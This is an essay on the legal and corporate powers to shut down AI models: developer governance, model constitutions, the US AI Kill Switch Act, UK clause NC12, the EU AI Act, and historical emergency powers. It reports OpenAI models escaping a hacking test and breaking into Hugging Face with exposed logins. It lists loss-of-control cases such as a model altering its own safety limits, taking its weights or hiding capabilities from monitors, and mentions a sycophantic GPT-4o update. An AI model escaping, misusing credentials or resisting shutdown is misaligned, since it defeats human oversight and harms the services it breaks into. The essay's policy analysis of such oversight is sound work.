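In practice, particular people hold a company's power over its models. Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run in November 2026, and a chief executive normally makes such decisions, subject to the board. Part of the Anthropic board's authority comes from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trust would gain the power to choose a majority of the directors, but that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's terms without its consent.

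Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation board's safety and security committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so the directors could not remove him for long against his will.

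These rules show who has the legal right to decide, but someone else may prevail. In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. A safety committee that halted a popular and profitable model would face similar pressure.

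None of these bodies answers to the people who would live under a governing AI. State attorneys general have some influence over OpenAI's foundation, but someone whose pension depended on the model would have no say in choosing the trustees, directors or committee members who could withdraw the model.

### The rules that developers write for their models

Developers also try to train their models to accept human control. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In it, the company asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to pause, correct or retrain it. Claude may object openly and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through lies, sabotage or escape.

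The constitution also says that Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to the businesses and agencies that build services on the model, and then to the users of those services. Where they disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making has the final say. The company says this is because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, and it does not claim special wisdom. A ministry that rented Claude to decide pension claims would therefore rank below its own supplier on safety questions, whatever authority the national constitution gave it.

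Anthropic did limit itself by asking Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. If someone has stolen the weights, or if people inside the company are bypassing its official processes, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive. This raises a problem similar to that of the dismissed guardian in the river basin, where two people claimed the same office. Claude would have to judge which humans were its legitimate overseers, probably with little information. Anthropic asks it not to resist a shutdown even then, so a mistaken judgement should at least not prevent people from turning it off.

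OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Earlier versions set out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules came first, followed by those of the businesses using its models and then the instructions of individual users. In those versions, OpenAI also told the models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown as goals of their own. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries that the company sets and subject to human oversight.

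Each company can rewrite its document and train the next model on the new version without a parliamentary vote, so neither document binds its author as a statute binds a minister. Anthropic has also said that its constitution does not fully fit some models it trains for specialised uses. Training is imperfect too, so a model may not follow the text its developer published. A state that wanted its governing model to obey a guardian and a court would have to include those rules in the training, then test whether the model followed them when the developer's instructions conflicted with them.

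## Shutdown powers written into law

In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and London proposed laws that would let a minister order an AI model to be shut down. The American proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give this power to the secretary of homeland security. The British proposal, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), is new clause 12 (NC12), which the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled for a government bill on cyber security.

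Neither proposal is law, and neither mentions governing models. But either power could in principle apply to a governing model that a state rented from a large developer or ran in a British data centre.

| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "covered incident", such as ten deaths, $100 million in damage, resistance to a shutdown or a loss of control | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system has helped to compromise a computer network, with a catastrophic risk |
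| Decider | Secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | Secretary of state |
| Permitted acts | Any proportionate action, including stopping the model, cutting off all users or suspending some accounts | Shutting down an AI system or a whole data centre |
| Duration | No limit | No limit, but a data centre must complete a post-mortem before it restarts |
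| Review | Reconsideration by the secretary, and a federal appeals court | High Court, with wide powers over enforcement measures only |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate in each House if possible |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Criminal offence to break the rules on equipment, drills and restarts |

NC12 would allow ministers to create the British power later through regulations, so many of its details would depend on those regulations.

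### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They moved around the internet for four days and used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

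Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the American bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, so the breach seems to explain the bill's timing better than its contents.

The breach might not even have counted as a covered incident. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The secretary could reply that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had escaped, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of a test. That interpretation is reasonable, but the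 secretary would be the one making it, and the company would have to comply before it could challenge it.

The bill's revenue threshold may leave a second gap. The bill covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means a particular model, a model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so the secretary would have no power over it until 2027 at the earliest. New models would then be exempt when people know least about them. If the phrase means all of a company's large models together, the gap disappears. The secretary could settle which meaning applies by changing the definition.

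### What counts as an emergency

Two of the events that would trigger the American power, ten deaths and $100 million in damage, are fairly easy to verify, though somebody still has to establish that the model caused them. Loss of control is much vaguer. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition does not require risk. It covers any model that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, such as a model that changes its own safety restrictions or gets hold of its own weights.

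By that standard, the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 might have qualified as an incident. OpenAI wanted the model to help people, and the model arguably learned to please them instead. The secretary's response would have to be proportionate, which would rule out shutting down ChatGPT for flattering people. But proportionality limits only the response. A secretary who wanted to find an incident could usually do so easily, because models often do things their developers did not intend.

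The sponsors present the power as narrower than this. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill would match this description more closely if its definition of a loss of control included those words.

The same triggers could miss the slow harm a governing model is likely to do. Suppose a benefits model wrongly refuses 9,000 people, and each loses $1,000 a month. At $9 million a month, the loss would take more than eleven months to reach $100 million, if withheld benefits count as economic damage. The model is not out of control either, because it is pursuing the goal the agency gave it, though badly. The secretary would have to wait almost a year to act, or stretch the definition.

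NC12 has a higher threshold. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one with a reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The case of the 9,000 claimants would almost certainly not meet this test. The case of the water model that fills a city's pipes from a poisoned reservoir might meet it if a court accepted that a water system working exactly as the model directed had suffered an "operational compromise".

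"Reasonable grounds" is an objective standard. A minister who sincerely believed in the danger but had no good evidence for it would be acting unlawfully, and a judge could ask to see the evidence. But a direction based on good evidence would be lawful even if the minister turned out to be wrong, for example if intelligence pointed to an imminent attack on the power grid and the cause was a faulty sensor. British judges have also been reluctant to press ministers on whether an emergency exists, as in the detention case of 2004.

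The American wording is stricter in one respect. The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred" before issuing an order, so a credible warning is not enough. But some of the listed incidents, such as a model concealing a capability from its monitors, can occur before anyone is hurt.

### The secretary who draws the boundary

The American bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and meets the revenue test. These thresholds seem to leave little room for favouritism, since a minister who disliked a small company could not simply bring it under the bill.

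But they are only the starting values. The secretary must update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology within ninety days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. In doing so, the secretary must consider the burden on small firms, national security, the models' capabilities and any other factors the secretary thinks relevant. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would also decide which incidents count. The bill does not give the agency that task, and the definition of an incident would stay as Congress wrote it.

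There are good reasons to let an agency update the numbers. The cost of computing falls, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful models today might miss equally powerful ones in three years. An agency can act sooner than Congress. It also normally gives public notice and takes comments before making a rule, which did not happen with Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

The same secretary decides which companies the power covers, whether an incident has happened, what the company must do about it, whether to reconsider, whether the company has complied and how large a fine it owes. The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the intelligence director, but neither can block an order. If a company fell just below the revenue threshold and had annoyed the administration, the secretary could lower the threshold in the annual update and soon afterwards find that a loss of control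 had occurred. A court might recognise this as a pretext, though each step would look lawful on its own, as the four halts did at the disability benefits agency.

Congress could reduce the problem while still allowing the thresholds to change. It could let one agency revise them and another determine when an incident has occurred, or it could require congressional approval for any change that would bring more companies under the law.

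The bill would also let the secretary have individual users suspended. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of a breach of the law or the company's terms of service, and an emergency order could require them to do so. After an incident, the secretary could therefore order a developer to cut off a particular newspaper or state agency, if this was a proportionate response to the incident. The developer could appeal, but the bill gives the customer no right of appeal.

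### Sixty days under the American bill

Suppose the secretary orders a developer to shut down its main model at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. A state benefits agency rents the model to decide claims.

- **Monday 1 March.** The developer must stop the model as soon as practicable, preserve its weights and operating records, and tell users about the order as far as it can. The agency learns of the order from the developer.
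- **Wednesday 3 March, 9 am.** The developer's 48 hours to ask the secretary for reconsideration run out. Asking does not suspend the order.
- **Monday 8 March.** If the developer asked at the last moment, the secretary's five days to answer run out. Silence counts as a refusal.
- **Friday 30 April.** The developer's sixty days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington run out.

The developer can go to court without waiting for the secretary's answer, so it could file on the first afternoon, but the court has no deadline for ruling. The court could suspend the order while it considered the case, as appeals courts generally can. In April 2026, however, the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and it did not rule on the designation until late September. On a similar schedule, the benefits agency would be without its model well into the autumn. If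 its clerks fell behind by 32,000 claims a month, as in the earlier example, about 200,000 people would be waiting after six months.

Forty-eight hours is a short time to investigate a complex fault. OpenAI took about two days to notice that its GPT-4o update had gone wrong and another day to undo it. A developer that found the real cause on the fourth day would be too late to ask for reconsideration, though it could still present the evidence to the court.

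After 30 April the order continues with no expiry date, and the secretary never has to show that the danger still exists. A developer that repaired the model in June could ask the secretary to lift the order, but the bill sets no procedure for this and no deadline for an answer. The developer might argue that the order was proportionate in March but no longer was by June. It would probably have to do so under general administrative law, because its sixty days under the bill would be over.

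The company could also refuse to obey. The secretary could then fine it up to $20 million a day, after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, and could ask the attorney general to seek a court order. After 25 days, the fines could reach $500 million, which would be a full year's revenue for a company that earned that much annually from its models. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its models could bear the fines more easily, but few executives would want to defend keeping a dangerous model running before a judge.

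Companies have fifteen days to report an incident to the secretary, which is slow for a law about emergencies. A model could misbehave for two weeks before the secretary heard of it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the British cyber security bill would require a first notification within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours.

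### Who may go to the High Court

NC12 appears to give the courts stronger powers than the American bill does. The High Court could confirm, vary or cancel the government's requirements, add new ones or order compensation. For instance, it could let half of a data centre reopen while engineers inspected the other half, and order the government to pay compensation if it had closed the whole site needlessly.

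But the clause gives the court these powers over enforcement, not over the shutdown direction itself. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate of 16 June, prints the subsections. Subsection 1 covers the shutdown direction. Subsection 4 requires operators to install the necessary equipment, hold regular drills and complete a post-mortem before restarting. Subsection 6 lets the minister close premises or turn off systems on a reasonable belief that an operator has broken those requirements or may be about to. The right to go to the High Court applies once the minister has used the subsection 6 powers.

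Oddly, an operator that neglected to install the equipment, leaving officials to turn off its data centre themselves, may ask the High Court for compensation. The clause gives no such right to an operator that obeyed a shutdown direction within minutes, even if it lost £10 million in business. The obedient operator could still seek ordinary judicial review, in which the court can cancel an unlawful direction. However, judges in such cases mainly ask whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether a better measure was available, and they rarely award damages.

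The offence has a similar gap. It covers failures to meet the requirements on equipment, drills and restarts, but the clause does not expressly make it a crime to ignore a direction. An operator that met all those requirements might therefore be able to refuse a direction without committing an offence. Ministers could probably close both gaps in the regulations, and Sobel may have expected them to. It is still strange to let the minister who gives an emergency order decide the penalty for disobeying it and whether there is a right to challenge it.

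Within seven days of a direction, the clause requires the minister to lay a report before parliament giving the reasons for the direction, and to take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. If American law had required this in June, Lutnick would have had to give Congress the reasons for his letter by the 19th, while both Claude models were still off. The American bill also requires a report to Congress, but the secretary could send it months later. Neither text requires the legislature to vote on whether the shutdown should continue, so the minister's direction would stay in force even after a hostile debate at Westminster.

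### The British refusal

Sobel's clause had eleven other sponsors from the Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru benches and one independent. It did not become part of the bill, which went to the House of Lords on 17 June. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers called for emergency shutdown powers again in early September.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) summarises the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available abroad or somebody else developed a similar one. A blunter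 version of the argument is the headline of Hale's (2026) report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*.

This is a good reason not to rely on a switch against an attack from abroad. Closing a data centre in Slough will not stop a hostile model in a foreign data centre from attacking British hospitals, and may take down the hospitals' own systems. But it is a weak objection to a switch for a governing model. If a model in Slough is wrongly refusing disability benefits to people in Leeds, stopping it will end the refusals even if copies of it are running in Virginia.

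British ministers would still have other powers if parliament rejected NC12. Part 4 of the same bill would let the secretary of state give directions to regulated bodies in the interests of national security, and the bill would regulate data centre operators. A minister might well argue that this power includes directing an operator to stop a dangerous system. Parliament would then have rejected a shutdown power with a catastrophic-risk test and a seven-day report, but left a more general power that lawyers could stretch to much the same use.

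A month later the government chose a different approach. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement of 12 October, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), announced plans for responding to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. He said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against the risk of losing control of AI, for example by having companies report near misses. The statement did not propose a power to shut down a model.

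The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them, with further regulations and consultation to follow. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Smith adds that the bill could cover a developer merely because a British energy company used its model, and complains that the government introduced the clause so late that parliament had only about a day to examine it properly.

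Inspection has an advantage over a shutdown switch because officials can find a fault before anyone has to choose between tolerating it and shutting the system down. Inspection can also be used to pressure developers. A foreign developer threatened with penalties might withdraw its model from Britain, and every agency that rented the model would then lose it without any minister having ordered a shutdown.

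Both bills are still pending. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the British bill on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take it up again on 7 December. The American bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Recall under the EU's AI Act

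The European Union already has a power of this kind. Its AI Act of 2024 treats AI models much like other products that a regulator can take off the market. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, the amount the American fine would reach after 75 days of defiance.

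The trigger is very loose, since the Commission may act where it is "necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about risk to the Union as a whole. The article sets no such condition for a recall, although a recall is the harsher step. General principles of EU law would still require the Commission to act proportionately and give reasons.

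The Act relies more on procedure to restrain the Commission. Its AI Office may first open a dialogue with the developer, and if the developer makes promises, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Lutnick obtained similar promises from Anthropic in June, but only after taking its models offline. The Commission must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. The developer then has about two months, as under the American bill, to ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it.

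National regulators have a separate power over particular AI systems, which is the part of European law that comes closest to covering AI that governs. Under the Act, software that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits is high-risk. If a regulator finds that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the operator does nothing, the regulator can ban the system provisionally, and must inform the other member states and the Commission. They generally have three months to object. If any of them does, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, and otherwise the ban counts as justified.

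So a regulator could order a benefits agency's model switched off for violating claimants' rights, without waiting for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. That would help the 9,000 people who were wrongly refused. But procedures designed for defective products may be too slow for a model that is poisoning a city's water, and the exception for urgency restores much of the discretion the normal procedure takes away.

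### "On a whim"

Critics of the American bill object to both the shutdown power and the switch itself. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill names the secretary as the person who would use them, but it is less clear about what could be shut off and when. The secretary can redraw the list of covered systems each year, and the definition of a loss of control could justify an order in a great many cases.

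The conservative columnist Jeff Charles exaggerates when he warns, in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026), that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The secretary would have to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response and defend both in court. But a company could lose months of business before the court ruled, so an order issued on a whim might achieve its purpose even if the company eventually won.

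Lieu replies that "Humans should be in control, not machines." That is a reason to have a shutdown power, but the critics are worried about the person who would hold it. Lieu argues more persuasively elsewhere that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to shut down a rogue model. The bill is a real improvement on the June export order because it would require the secretary to find a listed type of incident, let the company go to court, and give Congress a report. Moran defends the bill by saying that people must keep the ability to control the technology they build. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, adds that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their models down.

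The comparison with June also weakens the sponsors' case, because the bill would not make its procedure the only lawful way to order a shutdown. If an administration found the new procedure inconvenient, the commerce secretary could still send a developer a private letter under export control law, without a listed incident, a 48-hour appeal or a report to Congress. The sponsors could better answer the charge of a power grab by adding a short clause that makes the new power exclusive.

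Other critics think the switch itself is dangerous. An opinion piece in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the American government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to read the messages it protected. The piece calls instead for compulsory testing, stronger security and clear rules on liability. The comparison is imperfect, because the company would operate the switch on the secretary's order and the government would not get a key. Developers can also already stop models that run on their own computers. But a system designed to cut off every customer at once would attract hackers, who could do more damage with it if more public services depended on the model.

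The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue model that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked its operators out. A legal power to order a shutdown would then be useless, because the people who received the order could not carry it out. Sobel's clause does more to address this problem than the American bill does, because it requires regular drills. A drill could reveal that a switch does not work, or that the only engineer who knows how to use it has left.

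### The discretion that remains

Under the Kill Switch Act, an American secretary could not lawfully halt a model on a prediction alone. The secretary also could not have the developer delete the model, because the developer must preserve the weights. The secretary would still decide which companies the power covered, whether a model's goal was unintended, and when an order ended. The bill is ambiguous about rollbacks. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move services to "a backup system or an earlier version". The bill's list of emergency measures does not include such a move, but the list is not exhaustive, so a secretary might claim a power to order a rollback or even a replacement.

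Under NC12, a British minister would have less freedom to act on weak evidence and would have to give parliament the reasons within a week. The minister would have more freedom over the restart. A data centre could not reopen until its operator had taken measures to prevent a recurrence, but the clause does not specify who would judge whether those measures were enough. If the minister did, a data centre could stay closed until the minister was satisfied.

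The European Commission can act on the widest range of grounds, but in ordinary cases it has to hear from the developer first, and other countries can object to a national regulator's decision. The American bill would be more useful to an official who wanted to stop a model overnight for political reasons, provided the official could find an incident to cite.

None of these texts specifies who would decide benefit claims while the model was off. The American bill comes closest because it mentions backup systems, but it lets the secretary decide whether to require them. An agency that had dismissed its clerks would be notified of the shutdown, if practicable, but would still receive 40,000 new claims a month without the staff to decide them.

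## Time limits, separate declarers and ratification in emergency constitutions

The American shutdown bill would let one secretary find that there is an emergency, give the order and keep it in force indefinitely. Constitutions have long tried to prevent that combination. In some, one official declares the emergency and another uses the powers. In others, the legislature can revoke the measures, or they lapse unless enough legislators vote to renew them. The legal scholar Oren Gross has proposed instead that an official who breaks the law to prevent a disaster should have to admit it and ask the public for approval.

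### The consul and the dictator

Two consuls governed the Roman republic for one-year terms. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that they appoint a dictator. The consuls acted jointly or drew lots to decide who would make the appointment, but a consul could not appoint himself. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) explains that they therefore had every reason to resist, since declaring an emergency meant losing power.

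A Roman dictator served for at most six months and could not extend the term. He could put people to death, but he relied on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and by Ackerman's account, none of them broke the time limit or named another dictator on leaving office.

The old dictatorship fell out of use at the end of the third century BC. Sulla, a general who had won a civil war, revived it in 82 BC. Both consuls were dead, so an interim magistrate had the assembly pass a law that made Sulla dictator with no time limit and the power to rewrite the constitution. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, reformed the state and resigned within three years. In 49 BC, after the consuls had fled from Julius Caesar, a lower magistrate named him dictator. Caesar gave up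 the office after eleven days, but later took it for a year, then for ten years and, in early 44 BC, for life. A group of senators killed him soon afterwards.

Someone else formally appointed each man, but nobody in Rome could refuse a general who had just conquered Italy. Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who uses the emergency powers works only if the declarer is free to refuse. Sulla's commission to rewrite the constitution also brought him closer to Schmitt's sovereign dictator than to the ninety men who had held the office before him.

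In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), Ferejohn and Pasquino distinguish a constitutional model of emergency power from a legislative one. In the constitutional model, which descends from Rome, the constitution itself provides separate powers for emergencies. In the legislative model, parliament passes an ordinary statute that temporarily gives the executive special powers. This keeps the usual courts and procedures operating, but it separates normal from emergency rule less clearly, and the statute may remain law long after the danger has passed. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on a statute, and the American and British shutdown proposals would also work through legislation. In all three, the official who decides that there is an emergency also gives the order.

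The charter of the river basin's water model could follow Rome more closely. The guardian would declare that the model had failed, but someone else would take over the water system, perhaps an engineer drawn by lot from a list kept by the high court. The engineer would run the fallback for at most six months and could not change anyone's water rights or choose a successor. A guardian with friends in the uplands would therefore gain little by falsely declaring a failure.

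The same incentive could make the guardian slow to report a real fault, because reporting it would mean giving up control. The list might also be very short. If only the developer's staff know how the system works, outsiders could not run it, so the draw would have to pick a colleague of the people who built the faulty model.

Ackerman thinks the Roman arrangement is impractical for modern governments, since it would be odd to replace an experienced leader, such as Winston Churchill, just when things were at their worst. This objection is much weaker for an override, because the prime minister would stay in office and only control of one system would pass to someone else.

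### The Reichstag's power to revoke

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take the measures needed to restore public security and order. The president could use the army and suspend seven listed rights. Because the president both declared the emergency and used the powers, the main safeguard was the Reichstag, the elected house of parliament. The president had to inform it of every measure at once and withdraw any measure it voted to revoke.

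In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected part of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to balance the budget. President Hindenburg then enacted the plan by emergency decree. On 18 July a narrow majority voted to revoke the decree, and Brüning responded by reading out Hindenburg's order dissolving the Reichstag. On 26 July, with no parliament sitting, Hindenburg issued a revised version of the decree. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who had voted to revoke the decree, afterwards tolerated Brüning's government because they feared the alternative would be worse.

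Article 25 of the Weimar constitution let the president dissolve parliament only once for the same reason, but the president wrote the reasons, so he could dissolve it again by giving a new one. In September 1932 Hindenburg dissolved another Reichstag, citing the danger that it would demand the repeal of a recent emergency decree. The Reichstag passed five laws that year, while the president issued around sixty decrees.

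Together, the two articles let the president dismiss the only body that could overrule him and then reissue the decree. Each article was defensible by itself, since many constitutions let a head of state call an early election, and a duty to withdraw a decree on demand is a strong safeguard.

A government can also keep parliament from meeting without dissolving it. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) reports that Serbia banned gatherings of more than a hundred people four days before it declared a pandemic emergency in March 2020. The government then argued that parliament could not meet, so the emergency did not get the parliamentary confirmation that the constitution required. Mauritius suspended its national assembly, and the Thai government refused its parliament's request for an extraordinary session.

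Revocation worked in South Korea in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to vote 190 to 0 that he must lift it, and he did so before dawn. It helped that South Korean presidents have no power to dissolve the assembly. It also helped that the soldiers did not stop the vote by force, though no constitutional clause could have guaranteed that they wouldn't.

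To let parliament revoke an override, a charter would have to allow it to meet without the guardian's or the government's permission. The charter would also have to give the means of restarting the model to someone who answers to parliament or a court. Otherwise, a guardian could ignore the vote and leave the machines off.

Repeat orders are harder to prevent. If parliament revokes a halt on Tuesday, the guardian could order another on Wednesday for a different reason. Requiring a second body's consent to further halts for at least a few months after a revocation would help here too.

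A power to revoke also leaves the order in force until a majority votes to end it. Where the government controls parliament, the government's own supporters would have to vote against it.

### Rising majorities

Ackerman, a Yale law professor writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, wanted the state to be able to calm a frightened public without permanently taking away its liberties. Under his proposal, an emergency ends unless legislators keep voting to extend it, and the required majority rises over time. The executive may act alone for up to a week if the legislature is sitting, or up to two weeks if it is not. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months require 60% of the vote, the two after that 70%, and every later period 80%.

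If the guardian halted the benefits model on 1 March 2027 and parliament had 200 members, all of whom voted, a halt would need this much support:

| Period | Share needed | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 March | The guardian acts alone | None |
| 8 March to 8 May | Simple majority | 101 |
| 8 May to 8 July | 60% | 120 |
| 8 July to 8 September | 70% | 140 |
| Each two months after 8 September | 80% | 160 |

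By September, 41 members could end the halt by voting against it. Ackerman expects this to change behaviour long before then. An executive that will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use its powers mildly. Legislators who are afraid of looking weak can support the emergency at first and later oppose extending it, saying that they have already voted for it twice.

He also anticipates Hindenburg's tactic. After an emergency expires, the majority needed to declare a new one falls as gradually as it rose, so a guardian who lost the vote in September could not start again in October with 101 votes.

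The rising majorities give the executive a motive to hide its mistakes, since bad news could make it lose the next vote. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency. The opposition would propose three candidates for the chair, and the majority would pick the one it disliked least. A similar committee overseeing an override of the AI would need the model's test results and operating records, and staff who could interpret them. A guardian who was the only source of information about the fault would have a large advantage in every vote.

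South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. An emergency lasts 21 days, a majority of the National Assembly can extend it for up to three months, and any further extension needs 60%. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted about two years. A charter that required rising majorities to extend a halt of the AI would be just as easy to avoid if the guardian could get the same result by cancelling the developer's contract or calling the shutdown "maintenance".

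High thresholds are also effective only when the legislature is divided. El Salvador's state of emergency, which began in March 2022, must be renewed every thirty days, and the legislature renewed it every month for more than three years. The president's party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024, so even an 80% requirement would not have stopped the renewals after that election.

Time limits have a more basic problem when the threat is a faulty model. Ackerman designed his proposal for emergencies in which the state detains people without the usual evidence, so expiry frees people whom the state could not justify holding. When a halt expires, the model starts making decisions again. Even if it would still wrongly refuse 9,000 claimants in September, 41 legislators could return it to use by blocking an extension of the halt. They might do so because the clerks' backlog was worse, or because their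 voters were not among the 9,000.

Parliament could end the guardian's control on the expiry date but allow the model to restart only after an independent test. Until then, someone other than the guardian would control the fallback. The tester would have some of the guardian's former power, but not the power to decide who governed in the meantime.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) replied to Ackerman in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, mocking the fashionable talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril. Ackerman himself thought that no legal structure would save civil liberties if attacks became too frequent. He also considered his plan unrealistic as an amendment to the American constitution, though Congress could adopt much of it by statute.

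### Forty-eight American emergencies

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). The president must also state which legal powers the government will use. Congress can end an emergency, but since the 1980s it has needed either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

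Under Ackerman's plan, just over a fifth of the legislators could end an emergency after about six months. An American president can continue one without a vote in Congress, and opponents need two-thirds of both houses to stop him.

The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number of US national emergencies in force at 48. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when President Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, as Little (2025) notes. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year on 3 November, on the ground that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized".

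The American time limit sometimes ends an emergency by accident. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. President Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid in May 2020, and nobody seems to have formally ended or continued it. According to Powell's *Donald Trump Issues Order on 24 Nations, Trump Declares A National Emergency* (2026), he declared another emergency over grid equipment in August 2026.

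Most of the 48 emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, so the figure makes the record look worse than it is. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds little abuse of the other emergency powers before 2019. Until then, presidents had made only five declarations outside the sanctions law, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of 2001 and Hurricane Katrina. She dates the change to Trump's border emergency, which followed no sudden crisis. Some emergencies have also ended. President George W. Bush revoked the one for Katrina after eight weeks, and Congress ended the pandemic emergency in April 2023 by a resolution that President Biden signed.

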